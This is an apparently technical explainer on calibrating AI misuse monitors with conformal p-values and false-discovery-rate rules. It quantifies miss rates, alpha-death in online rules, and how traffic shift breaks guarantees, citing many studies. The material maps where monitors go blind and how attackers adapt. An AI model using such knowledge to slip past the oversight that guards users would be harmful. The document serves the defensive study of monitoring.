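In the running example, 100 of a million exchanges are misuse. If the operator releases everything, 0.01% of the released exchanges are misuse, so the operator meets a 1% cap on that share without any monitor.

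| Monitor | Misuse cases released | Misuse as a share of releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.01% |
| Catches 80 | 20 | 0.002% |
| Catches 99 | 1 | 0.0001% |

All three shares look negligible, but the harm comes from individual cases, and 100 successful attacks are much worse than one. The share can also fall without any gain in safety. If harmless traffic doubled while the same 100 misuse cases got through, the share would halve.

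The operator could set the cap at 0.002%, or one in 50,000. Because of the lower limit on p-values, this requires at least about 50,000 labelled exchanges from ordinary traffic, which would take more than 4,000 hours to label at five minutes each. That sample would contain only about five misuse cases, and with so few labels, BH would release nearly everything else only if the monitor caught all of them.

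The misuse that gets through has low scores, so reviewers would have to find it among the hundreds of thousands of exchanges that look harmless. Labelling only the highest-scoring calibration cases saves most of the work when the aim is to limit false flags, but it does not help to limit missed misuse.

### Capping the miss rate

A more useful quantity to cap is the miss rate. The operator collects known misuse cases, keeps them out of the monitor's training, and computes for each new exchange

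q = (1 + number of known misuse cases with scores at or below the new score) ÷ (number of known misuse cases + 1)

The monitor releases the exchange if q is at most β, the cap on the miss rate, and flags it otherwise. With 99 known misuse cases and a 10% cap, it releases an exchange only if at most nine of those cases score as low as the exchange does. By the same ranking argument as for benign cases, a new misuse case that is exchangeable with the 99 has at most a 10% chance of getting through. Huang and colleagues use the same result in the first step of their method, with wrong labels in place of misuse.

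Capping the share of misuse that is missed takes much less data than capping false flags. A 10% cap requires at least nine known misuse cases, and a 1% cap requires at least 99, regardless of how much traffic there is or how rare misuse is. Like the cap on false flags, this cap holds only on average over calibration sets. With 99 known cases and a 10% cap, about one calibration set in 20 would give a true miss rate above 15%. An operator who wants to be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 10% could use 29 known cases and flag everything that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring one.

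The cap on the miss rate holds for any mix of benign traffic, but it does not limit false flags. A monitor that assigned scores at random would have to flag about 90% of all exchanges to meet a 10% cap.

Unlike the cap on false flags, the cap on the miss rate assumes that future misuse resembles the known cases. Known misuse is rarely a random sample of all misuse, since an operator mostly knows about the cases it caught. Suppose a monitor has caught 80% of misuse, and the operator uses the caught cases to reset the monitor's threshold for a 10% miss rate. The new threshold misses 10% of the kind of misuse the monitor used to catch (8% of all misuse) and still misses the 20% it never caught, so the true miss rate is 28%, nearly three times the cap.

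An operator could ask testers to write misuse examples instead, but the cap would then apply to the testers' mix of methods, not the attackers'. User reports and investigations of real attacks can add cases that the monitor missed, but these are also unlikely to be a random sample. Even a representative set can become outdated, because attackers can change their methods once they learn what the monitor catches.

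### Grading the harm

A miss rate counts a crude scam email and a working cyberweapon equally. In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin replace the yes-or-no error with a harm L between 0 and 1, which is unknown for a new output until someone reviews it. They call a non-negative number E a risk-adjusted e-value if L × E averages at most 1. A high E is evidence that the harm is low. If the harm can only be 0 or 1, this is close to the usual definition of an e-value, with bad outputs taking the place of benign cases.

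Bai and Jin use these e-values to limit two risks:

| Risk | Definition | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal deployment risk (MDR) | Expected harm from a new output, counted as zero if the operator withholds it | There is a fixed budget for total harm |
| Selective deployment risk (SDR) | Expected value of the average harm per released output | Total harm may grow with the number of releases |

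To keep the MDR at or below α, the operator releases an output if E is at least 1/α. Every released output has αE ≥ 1, so its harm L is at most α × L × E. A withheld output does no harm. Since L × E averages at most 1, the expected harm is at most α. To limit the SDR, the operator runs e-BH on the same kind of e-values. If harm is yes-or-no, the SDR equals the FDR.

For the MDR, their recommended e-value leads to a simple rule. The operator releases an output if

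(1 + total harm of the calibration outputs that look at least as safe) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The 1 allows for the worst case, in which the new output does the maximum harm. With 999 calibration outputs and a 1% limit, the total harm in the numerator can be up to 9, from either nine outputs with the maximum harm or 90 with a harm of 0.1 each, for example.

Bai and Jin tested their method on drug candidates, predicted lengths of stay in intensive care, and chest X-ray reports written by a model. The X-ray test is the closest to monitoring a language model. They measured harm as a weighted count of the findings that a report missed or invented, compared with an expert's report. Each of 100 runs used 200 labelled reports to train a predictor of harm, 100 to calibrate the method and 200 as new cases. Both risks stayed within their limits on average, and the method still released a useful number of reports.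 In simulations with 1,000 calibration cases, methods based on general confidence bounds also stayed within the limits but released far fewer outputs.

Rarity is still a problem when harm is graded. Suppose an operator wants the expected harm from a million exchanges to be no more than that of ten worst-case exchanges. The MDR limit is then one in 100,000, and the rule needs about 100,000 labelled exchanges before it can release anything.

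The scale also needs a maximum. If a catastrophe counts as 1 and an ordinary scam as 0.001, limiting the total to the equivalent of ten scams would take about 100 million labelled exchanges. A lower maximum would require fewer, but a catastrophe would then count as no worse than some lesser harm.

Applying the same rule to known misuse cases alone would require labeling less ordinary traffic. With 99 graded misuse cases and a 10% limit, the monitor would release an exchange if the known misuse cases with the same or lower scores had a total harm of at most 9. The expected harm that gets through per misuse attempt would then be at most 10% of the maximum. This limit gives more weight to serious cases than a plain miss rate does, but it still assumes that new misuse resembles old misuse.

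### Stating both error rates

A company can usually meet a tighter limit on false flags by raising the monitor's threshold, but the monitor will then miss more misuse. In the phishing study by Bista and colleagues, conformal calibration cut Claude Sonnet 4's false-positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8%. The share of phishing emails it missed rose from 6.2% to 12.5%, which the false-positive rates alone would not show.

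A monitor with a low rate of false flags can still miss much of the misuse. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested four models built for content moderation. All had lower average false-alarm rates than the 33% average for general-purpose models, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Some of those items were outside the categories the models were meant to cover.

Sometimes no threshold keeps both rates acceptably low. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested safety classifiers on instructions to robots. Even with thresholds loose enough to flag seven of 71 benign instructions, the classifiers missed 13% to 62% of instructions whose harm was only implied. They also flagged up to 13 of 51 harmless control instructions.

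An operator in this position could use two thresholds. The monitor would act automatically on the exchanges that BH selects under the false-flag cap, and release those that pass the test based on known misuse. Reviewers would check the rest. In the running example, BH would rarely flag anything under a 10% cap if a higher threshold did not improve the monitor's ratio of catch rate to false-positive rate. Reviewers would then check nearly all of the 1,080 exchanges above the original threshold, which still misses 20% of misuse.

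## Can the limit hold on a stream that never ends?

BH ranks the whole batch before it flags anything. That suits decisions that can wait, such as choosing which exchanges to send to reviewers at the end of the day. A monitor that blocks exchanges must decide on each one as it arrives, and it cannot withdraw a block once the user has seen it. In the example with ten new cases, BH flagged the case with a p-value of 0.07 only because three others looked more suspicious. If that case had arrived first, the monitor would have had to decide without the other three p-values.

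With a fixed limit on each p-value, a monitor can judge each exchange as it arrives, but this does not cap the FDR. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* that on a long stream of benign cases, such a limit will almost certainly produce a flag eventually, so the FDR approaches 100%. One remedy is to give the exchanges different limits that add up to at most 10%, however many exchanges arrive, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false flag to at most 10%. But the limits have to shrink towards zero, and correct flags don't raise them again.

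### An error budget that flags replenish

In 2008, Dean Foster and Robert Stine published alpha-investing, a rule that does restore them. The monitor starts with an error budget, uses part of it on each test, and regains some with each flag. Their rule capped only the mFDR, which weights every flag equally. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2015) introduced two rules, LOND and LORD, that also cap the FDR.

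Ramdas and colleagues explain the budget with a simple estimate. If the monitor flags an exchange when its p-value is at most 0.001, the test level is 0.001, and the test adds at most 0.001 false flags on average. Therefore

estimated false-flag share = sum of all test levels so far ÷ max(1, number of flags so far)

An online rule sets its levels so that this estimate never exceeds the cap, α. With a 10% cap, the levels can total at most 0.1 before any flags and at most 2 after 20 flags. The first flag does not raise this limit, because the formula divides by 1 whether there has been one flag or none.

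LOND, short for "levels based on number of discoveries", uses

level for exchange t = α × γₜ × (number of earlier flags + 1)

where γ₁, γ₂ and so on are positive numbers, fixed in advance, that add up to at most 1. One choice is 0.61 ÷ t².

If the monitor wrongly flags exchange t, the total number of flags is at least the number of earlier flags plus 1, so this false flag adds at most 1 ÷ (earlier flags + 1) to the false-flag share. The probability of a false flag at t is at most the test level, α × γₜ × (earlier flags + 1). The factor (earlier flags + 1) cancels, so the average contribution is at most α × γₜ. These contributions add up to at most α, however long the stream runs. The argument assumes that each benign p-value stays valid given the number of earlier flags, which is true if the p-values are independent.

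LORD (levels based on recent discovery) sets the level according to the time since earlier flags. The original version restarts the sequence γ at every flag. Ramdas and colleagues improved it with LORD++, which gives each flag its own sequence and adds the sequences together. Javanmard and Montanari proved in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) that a broad family of alpha-investing rules caps the FDR if benign p-values are independent of all the others.

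The order of arrival matters a great deal. For the ten p-values in the earlier example, with a 20% cap and γₜ = 0.61 ÷ t², the rules raise these numbers of flags:

| Order of arrival | LOND | LORD++ | BH on the whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious first | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Least suspicious first | 0 | 0 | 4 |

LORD++ can flag more than BH when early flags loosen the threshold for later tests, but a monitor cannot control the order in which messages arrive.

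Two later rules, SAFFRON and ADDIS, save part of the budget. SAFFRON counts only tests with p-values above a cut-off such as 0.5 against the budget, and counts each one double. About half of benign exchanges have p-values that high, so benign exchanges use the same amount in total, but misuse cases with low p-values use none. ADDIS also allows for benign p-values that tend to be higher than they need to be, as happens when a monitor gives many exchanges the same score. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) report in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* that the two rules improve on LORD only slightly, and typically only when more than half of the cases are anomalies. When anomalies are rare, all three perform equally badly.

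### How a quiet stretch disables the monitor

With a 10% cap, LOND's level at exchange t is 0.061 ÷ t² until the first flag. With 100,000 benign calibration cases, no conformal p-value can be lower than about 1 in 100,000. The level falls below that at the 78th exchange, which arrives after about seven seconds at a million exchanges a day. A monitor that has flagged nothing by then can never flag anything. If one exchange in 10,000 is misuse, the chance that any misuse has arrived by that point is less than 1%.

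Ramdas and colleagues call this loss of the budget "alpha-death". Under LOND with these levels, flags postpone it but cannot prevent it. Even if the monitor had flagged every exchange so far, the level would be 0.061 ÷ t, which becomes too low to allow another flag after about 6,000 exchanges. The original LORD restarts its levels at each flag, but flags then remain possible for only another 77 exchanges. In the running example, a correct flag comes once in 12,500 exchanges on average. To last that long without a flag, LOND would need about 2.6 billion calibration cases.

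Levels that fall more slowly help somewhat. Ramdas and colleagues suggest a sequence that falls only a little faster than 1/t, and LOND would last about 375 exchanges with it. No sequence can keep the monitor working for more than 10,000 exchanges without a flag, because 10,000 levels of 1 in 100,000 use up the whole 10%. Slower-falling levels also have to start lower, which makes early misuse harder to flag.

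The same arithmetic applies after the first flag. With this calibration set, any rule that keeps the estimated share within 10% can usefully test at most 10,000 exchanges per flag. For one correct flag in 12,500 exchanges, the operator needs 125,000 calibration cases, the number at which BH could flag the 80 misuse cases by themselves. That number is enough for an online rule only if the rule spreads its budget almost evenly, and rules whose levels fall after each flag don't spread it that way.

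### Batches and fading memory

An operator can avoid alpha-death by collecting exchanges for an hour or a day and running BH on each batch. Reviews and bans can usually wait that long, but blocks can't. And when there are many small, mostly benign batches, a 10% cap on each does not keep the overall share of false flags near 10%.

*Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) lowers the cap to compensate. It runs BH on a moving set of m recent cases with

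α′ = α ÷ (1 + (1 − α) ÷ (m × π))

where π is the share of anomalies. If one exchange in 10,000 is misuse, a 10% cap becomes 9.9% for sets of a million and 5.3% for sets of 10,000. For a set of one, the rule reduces to a fixed p-value limit of about 1 in 90,000, which a monitor could apply immediately. That limit would produce about 11 false flags in a million exchanges. They would make up 10% of flags if the monitor caught all 100 misuse cases, but 12% if it caught 80. The operator also has to know how common misuse is, and avoiding that guess was much of the reason for using BH.

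Another solution is to give old decisions less weight. Ramdas and colleagues define a decaying-memory FDR, in which the weight of every past flag is multiplied by δ, a number slightly below 1, with each new exchange. They wanted to address both alpha-death and a problem they call "piggybacking". After a wave of real attacks, a monitor that weights all past flags equally has a large budget and loose levels, so it may raise a burst of false flags while the FDR over the whole stream stays within the cap.

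Their remedy for alpha-death is to stop testing until the old flags have faded, and then start again. Rebjock and colleagues object that the monitor would miss even the most blatant cases during the pause, and that nobody has proved that the cap survives the restart. They instead give the test level a minimum of

α × η × (1 − δ)

where η is a constant added to the number of remembered flags when calculating the share. The level never falls below this minimum, however long ago the last flag was.

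In their simulations, with streams of 20,000 cases, a 10% cap and δ = 0.99, the ordinary rules stopped detecting anything as anomalies became rare. The fading versions kept detecting them, but a larger share of their flags was wrong. In the running example, with δ = 0.99 and η = 1, the minimum level is 0.1%, the same as the original false-positive rate, so a million exchanges would still produce about 1,000 false flags and 80 correct ones. The decaying-memory cap holds anyway, because a flag loses half its weight within 69 exchanges. For most of the stream, the total weight of past flags is therefore close to zero, and the share of false flags counts as almost zero too.

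A longer memory gives a more meaningful cap. With δ = 0.9999, a flag loses half its weight after about 6,900 exchanges, and the minimum level is 1 in 100,000, just high enough for a monitor with 100,000 calibration cases to raise a flag. If all 80 detectable misuse cases score higher than every calibration case, the monitor should raise at most about 20 false flags alongside them. False flags could still make up 20% of all flags instead of 10%.

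Rebjock and colleagues found that their rules for such a monitor offered about the same trade-off between precision and detection as fixed thresholds, but the rules let an operator choose the target precision in advance without labelled anomalies.

### When exchanges are related

The dependence that a shared calibration set creates matters more online, because earlier flags determine later levels. With 99 benign calibration cases, a new benign exchange has a 1 in 100 chance of outscoring them all. If it does, the chance that the next benign exchange also outscores all 99 nearly doubles, to 2 in 101.

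LOND's guarantee extends to PRDS, the kind of positive dependence that conformal p-values have, as Xu and Ramdas (2023) note in *Online multiple testing with e-values*. The usual guarantees for LORD and SAFFRON require p-values that stay valid given all earlier decisions, and conformal p-values from a fixed calibration set don't meet this requirement.

People who send many related messages also make the tests dependent. If a monitor wrongly flags one of 50 nearly identical prompts, it will probably flag the others too, and under LORD each false flag increases the budget for later tests. Some versions of LORD and SAFFRON handle dependence between neighbouring tests by ignoring recent flags when they set the next level. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) covers the case where that dependence is positive. On a busy service, however,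 thousands of other exchanges may come between two messages from the same person, so the neighbourhood would have to be very large.

Xu and Ramdas's rule, e-LOND, keeps the limit under any dependence. It uses the same levels as LOND and flags an exchange if its e-value is at least 1 ÷ level. The proof resembles the one for e-BH. If exchange t is flagged, its e-value E times its level is at least 1, so a false flag adds at most α × γₜ × E to the false-flag share. A benign exchange's e-value averages at most 1, so the total is at most α on average. The corresponding rule for p-values, r-LOND, typically divides LOND's levels by the same factor used to correct BH for worst-case dependence, which is 14.4 by the millionth exchange.

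With score-ratio e-values, e-LOND would cover the 50 similar prompts under the same condition as e-BH, but it does not prevent alpha-death. Those e-values cannot exceed n + 1. With 100,000 calibration cases and levels falling as 1/t², e-LOND also has to raise its first flag within 77 exchanges, or it can never raise one. A first flag at the tenth exchange already requires an e-value of about 1,600.

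Xu and Ramdas had a similar problem when they tested their rules on drug candidates for HIV. Even with a 50% cap, e-LOND found fewer of the active molecules than any other rule, because its e-values were almost always too low. A version that multiplies the required e-value by a random number between 0 and 1 found the most, but its flags depend partly on chance.

*Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values* (2024) gives a lower bound on the number of correct flags, rather than a cap on an average. The bound holds with a chosen probability, even when the e-values depend on each other in arbitrary ways.

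### Learning from reviewed cases

Unlike these rules, the one in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) uses reviewers' findings. It restores part of the budget when a reviewer confirms that an exchange was misuse. A test on a misuse case cannot produce a false flag, so the rule can leave that test's level out of the estimated number of false flags and use it for later tests.

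Refunds are small when misuse is rare. If 100 exchanges in a million are misuse and all the test levels are similar, refunds come to 0.01% of the spending. The cases of interest were far more common in the experiments by Lu and colleagues, making up between 25% and 69% of four real datasets, on job candidates, diabetes, incomes and aircraft wing noise. With a 30% cap, the refunding version of LORD++ found 31%, 16%, 13% and 68% of these cases, while ordinary LORD++ and LOND found about 1% at most. Some of that gain came because the new methods also used feedback to pick the most promising of three models at each step, whereas LORD++ used one at random.

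The assumptions about feedback are also demanding. Refunds still work if labels arrive late or only for flagged cases, as they would in most review queues. But if only flagged cases are labeled, the refunding version of SAFFRON is identical to SAFFRON, because SAFFRON already deducts nothing for low p-values.

Lu and colleagues make the conformal p-values of benign exchanges independent by adding each exchange to the calibration set once it is labeled benign. This works because a new benign exchange's rank among all earlier ones is independent of how those earlier ones rank among themselves. But their main result requires a label for every exchange, flagged or not, before the next one arrives, which is infeasible for a million exchanges a day.

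Even then, the proof covers only the mFDR, and only for cautious versions in which confirmed false flags, but not correct ones, replenish the budget. This rule is needed because benign p-values may still depend on those of misuse cases. The less cautious versions have no such proof, but they stayed within the cap in simulations.

Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025), in *Online selective conformal inference*, do without p-values. Applied to misuse, their method, OnlineSCI, would flag an exchange when its estimated probability of misuse exceeds a threshold, and adjust the threshold after each flag:

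- If the flag was false, the threshold rises by (1 − α) × step.
- If the flag was correct, the threshold falls by α × step.

With a 10% target and equal step sizes, one false flag raises the threshold as much as nine correct flags lower it, so the changes balance when 10% of flags are false. The steps shrink as flags accumulate. If the scoring model stays fixed, reviewers need to label only the flagged exchanges. The method assumes that each label arrives before the next decision, so a monitor would have to keep its threshold unchanged while reviewers catch up.

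The guarantee limits the actual false-flag share, not its average, and holds for any sequence of exchanges, including one whose content drifts. With the step sizes that Humbert and colleagues recommend, the limit is α + 2 ÷ N^(1/4) after N flags:

| Flags so far | Limit on the false-flag share with a 10% target |
|---|---|
| 100 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 30% |
| 1,000,000 | 16% |

A monitor that raises 89 flags per million exchanges would need about 112 million exchanges to reach the second row. Larger steps tighten the limit sooner, but they make the threshold vary more.

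In practice, the false-flag share can approach the target much faster. Humbert and colleagues simulated a stream in which 20% of cases should have been flagged and were fairly easy to recognise, and the share settled near 10%. LORD, which does not use labels, flagged nothing in the same run. OnlineSCI selected eight photographs from a sequence of 20, one of them wrongly, while LORD++, SAFFRON and one of the feedback rules from Lu and colleagues selected none.

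OnlineSCI can also stop flagging permanently, as in alpha-death. If the threshold reaches 1, the monitor flags nothing, so it receives no more labels and never lowers the threshold. In the simulation, the threshold started at 0.5 and the first step size was 1, so a false first flag would have raised the threshold to 1.4 and stopped all further flagging. Humbert and colleagues prove that any useful method with this kind of guarantee has some risk of freezing, and suggest restarting with settings based on the data collected so far.

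A restart cannot help if the monitor is too inaccurate to meet the target. In the version of the running example where the ratio of catch rate to false-positive rate never exceeds 800, about 93% of flags are wrong at any threshold. With a 10% target, the threshold would keep rising until the monitor froze again.

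## What happens when traffic stops resembling the calibration data?

Every cap on false flags described so far assumes that new benign exchanges resemble those in the calibration set, but traffic on a live service keeps changing. Whether a change breaks the guarantee depends partly on the set-up. The outlier set-up requires only that benign traffic stay the same, while the selection set-up also requires that misuse and its share of traffic stay the same.

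| Change | Outlier set-up | Selection set-up |
|---|---|---|
| More misuse, or new kinds of it | Still valid | Broken |
| New users, languages or products | Broken if benign traffic changes | Broken |
| New version of the AI model | Broken | Broken |
| Retrained monitor | Broken until the operator rescores the calibration set | Broken until the operator rescores the calibration set |
| New misuse policy | Broken until reviewers relabel the calibration set | Broken until reviewers relabel the calibration set |

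In the selection set-up with yes-or-no labels, more misuse breaks the assumption, but the stated cap on the FDR still holds because the true limit falls with the benign share of new traffic. Less misuse raises the limit, but only slightly when misuse is rare. If one case in 10,000 was misuse in the calibration data, a 10% cap can rise to at most 10.001%.

Retraining the monitor is the easiest change to handle. The operator can run the new monitor on the old calibration cases, as long as none of them were in its training data. A new version of the AI model is harder to handle, because the old cases include the previous model's replies. The operator can rerun old prompts through the new model, but people may ask a more capable model for different things.

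New kinds of benign traffic are the most serious problem for the outlier set-up. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal states, as detectors of requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones, and one common design flagged too many harmless long prompts. New designs largely fixed the problem with long prompts, but other changes, such as multi-turn conversations, remained difficult. An operator who had calibrated the older design on short prompts could have seen many false flags after launching a product that let people paste in whole codebases.

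### How much damage a small shift can do

A general bound covers any change in benign traffic. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the benign traffic changes,

new false-positive rate ≤ old false-positive rate + total variation distance

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) introduced a bound of this type for conformal prediction. Correia and Louizos (2025) give a short proof in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. For a case with a given score, the chance of a false flag, averaged over calibration sets, is between 0 and 1, so its average can differ between two distributions by at most their total variation distance.

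In the running example, a 10% cap requires a false-positive rate of about 1 in 112,000, or 0.000009. A distance of 0.001 would allow the rate to rise to 0.001009, which is 113 times as high.

Traffic could stop resembling the calibration data if one benign exchange in 1,000 came from a popular new security course and looked more suspicious than anything in the calibration set. The course would then add about 1,000 false flags. BH would count these as discoveries and loosen its threshold, which would add slightly more. With 125,000 calibration cases, it would flag about 1,200 exchanges in total: 80 misuse cases, 1,000 from the course and about 120 other benign ones. About 93% of the flags would be wrong, as with the original threshold.

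The bound describes the worst case. If the new exchanges were about cooking, the distance would be the same, but the monitor might raise no extra false flags. But the bound guarantees that the false-positive rate will at most double only if no more than about nine benign exchanges in a million are of a new kind, and a live service is unlikely to be that stable.

*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives a tighter bound that uses only the scores. It replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest difference, at any score, between the share of calibration cases and the share of new traffic below that score. In one of its examples, the new bound still supports prediction intervals with 90% coverage where the total variation bound guarantees nothing.

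But measuring this distance to within 0.00001 with 95% confidence would take about 18 billion benign cases by the standard formula. Collecting a new calibration set would take far less work.

Correia and Louizos propose an easier quantity to estimate, the average change in the error rate over all possible target rates. They also use unlabelled new data to reweight the calibration cases and reduce this change. For a misuse monitor, though, the average doesn't show how much the error rate changes at the monitor's threshold. In the security course example, the average change is only about 0.0005, even though the false-positive rate at the threshold rises more than a hundredfold.

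### Giving calibration cases different weights

An operator can do better by knowing how the traffic changed. Suppose 10% of benign exchanges used to be in French and now 50% are, but French exchanges themselves are the same as before, and so are English ones. This is a covariate shift, a change in which inputs arrive while the relation between input and correct label stays the same. (A new misuse policy is a concept shift, because the same input can get a different label.)

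The operator gives each calibration case a weight w, which is how common that kind of input is in new benign traffic divided by how common it was in the old. Here w is 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5, for French and 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, for English. The weighted conformal p-value is

p = (w of the new case + total w of calibration cases scoring at least as high) ÷ (w of the new case + total w of all calibration cases)

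With equal weights, this is the ordinary formula. *ConfHit* (2026) sets out the two versions side by side. The usual ranking argument still works, except that when we pool a new benign case with the calibration cases, the probability that it is any given member of the pool is proportional to that member's weight instead of equal for all members.

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so we can use 9 for French and 1 for English. Suppose the calibration set has 89 English and 10 French cases, and two cases in each language score at least as high as a new English exchange. The ordinary p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. The weighted p-value is (1 + 2 + 18) ÷ 180, or about 0.12. It is higher because the monitor tends to give French exchanges higher scores, so a high score is less unusual than it was.

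Weighting increases the amount of calibration data needed. A French exchange that outscores all 99 calibration cases gets a p-value of 9/188, or 0.048, compared with 0.01 without weights. In the running example, a French exchange would need about 625,000 calibration cases to get a p-value as low as 125,000 cases would give without weights.

The method also needs some overlap between old and new traffic, since weighting cannot correct for a language missing from the calibration set. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) warns that if new traffic is concentrated where calibration data are sparse, a few cases get very large weights and the results become unstable.

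Sometimes the operator knows the weights exactly. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) gives the example of a company that includes extra female customers in its reference set of normal transactions to balance the sexes. A misuse team could similarly label extra exchanges about security and use the sampling rates to correct for the oversampling.

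### Why BH needs a replacement, at least in theory

Jin and Candès show that weighted p-values can lack the positive dependence that BH's guarantee relies on. Chance variation in the calibration set can lower one p-value while raising another. Suppose the calibration set in the example had contained only five French cases, with one instead of two scoring above the new exchange. The new exchange's p-value would fall from 0.12 to 12/140, or 0.09. But the p-value of a more suspicious English exchange, outscored only by the two English cases, would rise from 3/180 to 3/140, because the total weight is lower.

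*Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) cites this failure as the reason for weighted conformalised selection, Jin and Candès's replacement for BH. It gives each of the m new cases its own threshold:

1. For new case j, add it to the calibration set with its weight, and compute every other new case's p-value as the weighted share of this larger set that scores higher.
2. Run BH on these p-values, with case j's own set to zero, and call the number of flags Rⱼ.
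3. Keep case j as a candidate if its weighted p-value is at most α × Rⱼ ÷ m.
4. After doing this for every case, find the largest r for which at least r candidates have an Rⱼ of r or less, and flag those candidates.

The last step is equivalent to e-BH with an e-value of m/(αRⱼ) for each candidate and 0 for every other case. If the weights are correct and the cases are independent, the FDR stays within the cap. However, this version flagged nothing in some of Jin and Candès's simulations, and they recommend variants that multiply each Rⱼ by a random number between 0 and 1. These variants flag more cases, but the flags depend partly on chance. A direct implementation would also run BH a million times on a batch of a million exchanges.

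Plain BH stayed within its cap in all the experiments. On a dataset of a bank's marketing calls, BH and the new procedure disagreed on at most five of about 3,700 cases. The experiments left open whether BH always stays within its cap with weighted p-values.

*Almost Controlled* proves that BH can exceed its FDR cap. In one counterexample, with 80 calibration cases, eight new cases and a 10% cap, the FDR is 11.36%. The excess comes from a group of misuse cases that share a p-value very close to one of BH's limits. Whether they fall within the limit depends on the calibration set. The sets that let them in loosen BH's threshold and also tend to make benign cases look suspicious.

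The counterexample is extreme, since its largest weight is 137 times its smallest. The paper also limits how bad things can get. Let B be the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, n the number of calibration cases, and

x = B × m ÷ (n × α)

When x is small, the FDR exceeds the cap by a fraction of at most order √x. The full bound, for a 10% cap and a B much smaller than n, is about

FDR ÷ α − 1 ≤ 1.6 × √x + 5.6 × x

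With 125,000 calibration cases and a million exchanges, x is 80 × B. In the French example B is 9, so x is 720 and the bound on the FDR is about 4,100 times the cap, which is meaningless because the FDR cannot exceed 100%. Even with equal weights, when BH keeps its cap exactly, the bound would be more than 460 times the cap. If the paper's figures for smaller batches extrapolate to this one, an operator would need about 380 million × B calibration cases, or 3.4 billion here, to prove that the FDR was at most 13% instead of 10%.

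The real excess is probably much smaller. The paper's searches for bad configurations covered hundreds of them, with up to 1,024 new cases, and the FDR never exceeded 1.52 times the cap. At that ratio, the FDR under a 10% cap would be about 15%. The main cause of the excess also seems to disappear in the outlier set-up when B is very small compared with n, although the proof uses a simplified model. Getting the weights wrong is a bigger concern for an operator.

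### When the weights are unknown

Most operators would have to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Jin and Candès show that, for their procedure, the FDR is at most about γ² times the cap if every estimated weight is within a factor of γ of the true weight. With a 10% cap, that limit is about 14.4% if the weights are off by up to a factor of 1.2, and about 40% if they are off by up to a factor of two.

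The factor γ covers the worst error for any input, however rare. Rare benign inputs that look like misuse matter most to a monitor, and their weights are also the hardest to estimate. New unlabelled traffic also contains misuse, so a flexible classifier could mistake a wave of attacks for a change in benign traffic. It would then give more weight to benign cases that resemble the attacks, which would hide the attacks. Basing the weights only on broad features such as language or product would reduce this risk.

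In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem, in which a system must answer a minimum share of questions while keeping wrong answers below a limit. They prove that if the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, no method can match what is possible with known weights, however much data it has. In simulations with 1,024 settings, their method could certify 583 when given the weights but only eight when it had to estimate them. Neither version issued a false certificate. A standard weighted conformal method, which does not guarantee both requirements, clearly violated them in 40 settings.

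A simpler case is a subpopulation shift, in which the same groups appear in different proportions. If the operator can identify each exchange's group, such as its language, they can use a separate calibration set for each group, and the calibration stays valid when the proportions change.

*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) covers groups that the operator cannot see directly. Its method trains a classifier to predict the group and weights the calibration cases by the classifier's predictions. The paper proves that this works if the predicted proportions are right on average for every mix of groups that might occur. Using the threshold for the most difficult group also works for any mix, but it was far too cautious in the paper's experiments.

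For cases where nobody has defined the groups, Wang and colleagues use a method that has no guarantee: they weight calibration cases by their similarity to the new case. They tested it on detecting false answers by Llama-3-8B, a language model, with changing mixtures of trivia and maths questions. An ordinary threshold caught roughly the intended share of false answers on average, but the share varied widely between mixtures. Similarity weighting made the share much steadier.

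In the image experiments, the similarity method kept only the 10% of calibration cases most like the new one. At that rate, a monitor that needs 125,000 comparable cases would have to start with 1.25 million.

### Correcting the threshold as labels arrive

An operator can also adjust the threshold after each mistake, without modelling the shift at all. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does this with a simple rule. Applied to a monitor's false-positive rate, it would be

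new level = old level + step × (target rate − error)

where the error is 1 if the monitor has just flagged a benign exchange and 0 if it has correctly let one through. The level is the limit on the p-value. After T benign exchanges, the average error rate differs from the target by at most about 1 ÷ (T × step), whatever the traffic does. (OnlineSCI, from the previous section, uses a similar idea to control the false-flag share.)

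The guarantee requires a label for every exchange, and it limits only the long-run average rate of false flags. With a target of 1 in 112,000 and a step of 0.02, one false flag pushes the level below zero, and the monitor then flags nothing for about the next 112,000 benign exchanges. It can therefore meet its target by alternating between normal operation and long pauses. Smaller steps shorten the pauses but take longer to correct the threshold after traffic shifts.

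Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, tested whether weighting adds anything to such updates. Their method gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one, relies on recent prompts when the current one is unfamiliar, and updates the level after each result. They compared it with simpler rules on artificial data and on real model outputs. The table shows how often the risk exceeded the threshold in the 150 steps after a shift, with a target of 10%:

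| Method | Artificial data | Toxicity of GPT-2's text |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 80.2% | 14.4% |
| PromptShift-CRC without updates | 21.4% | 11.2% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.0% | 9.5% |
| Recent prompts, equal weights, with updates | 8.8% | 10.0% |

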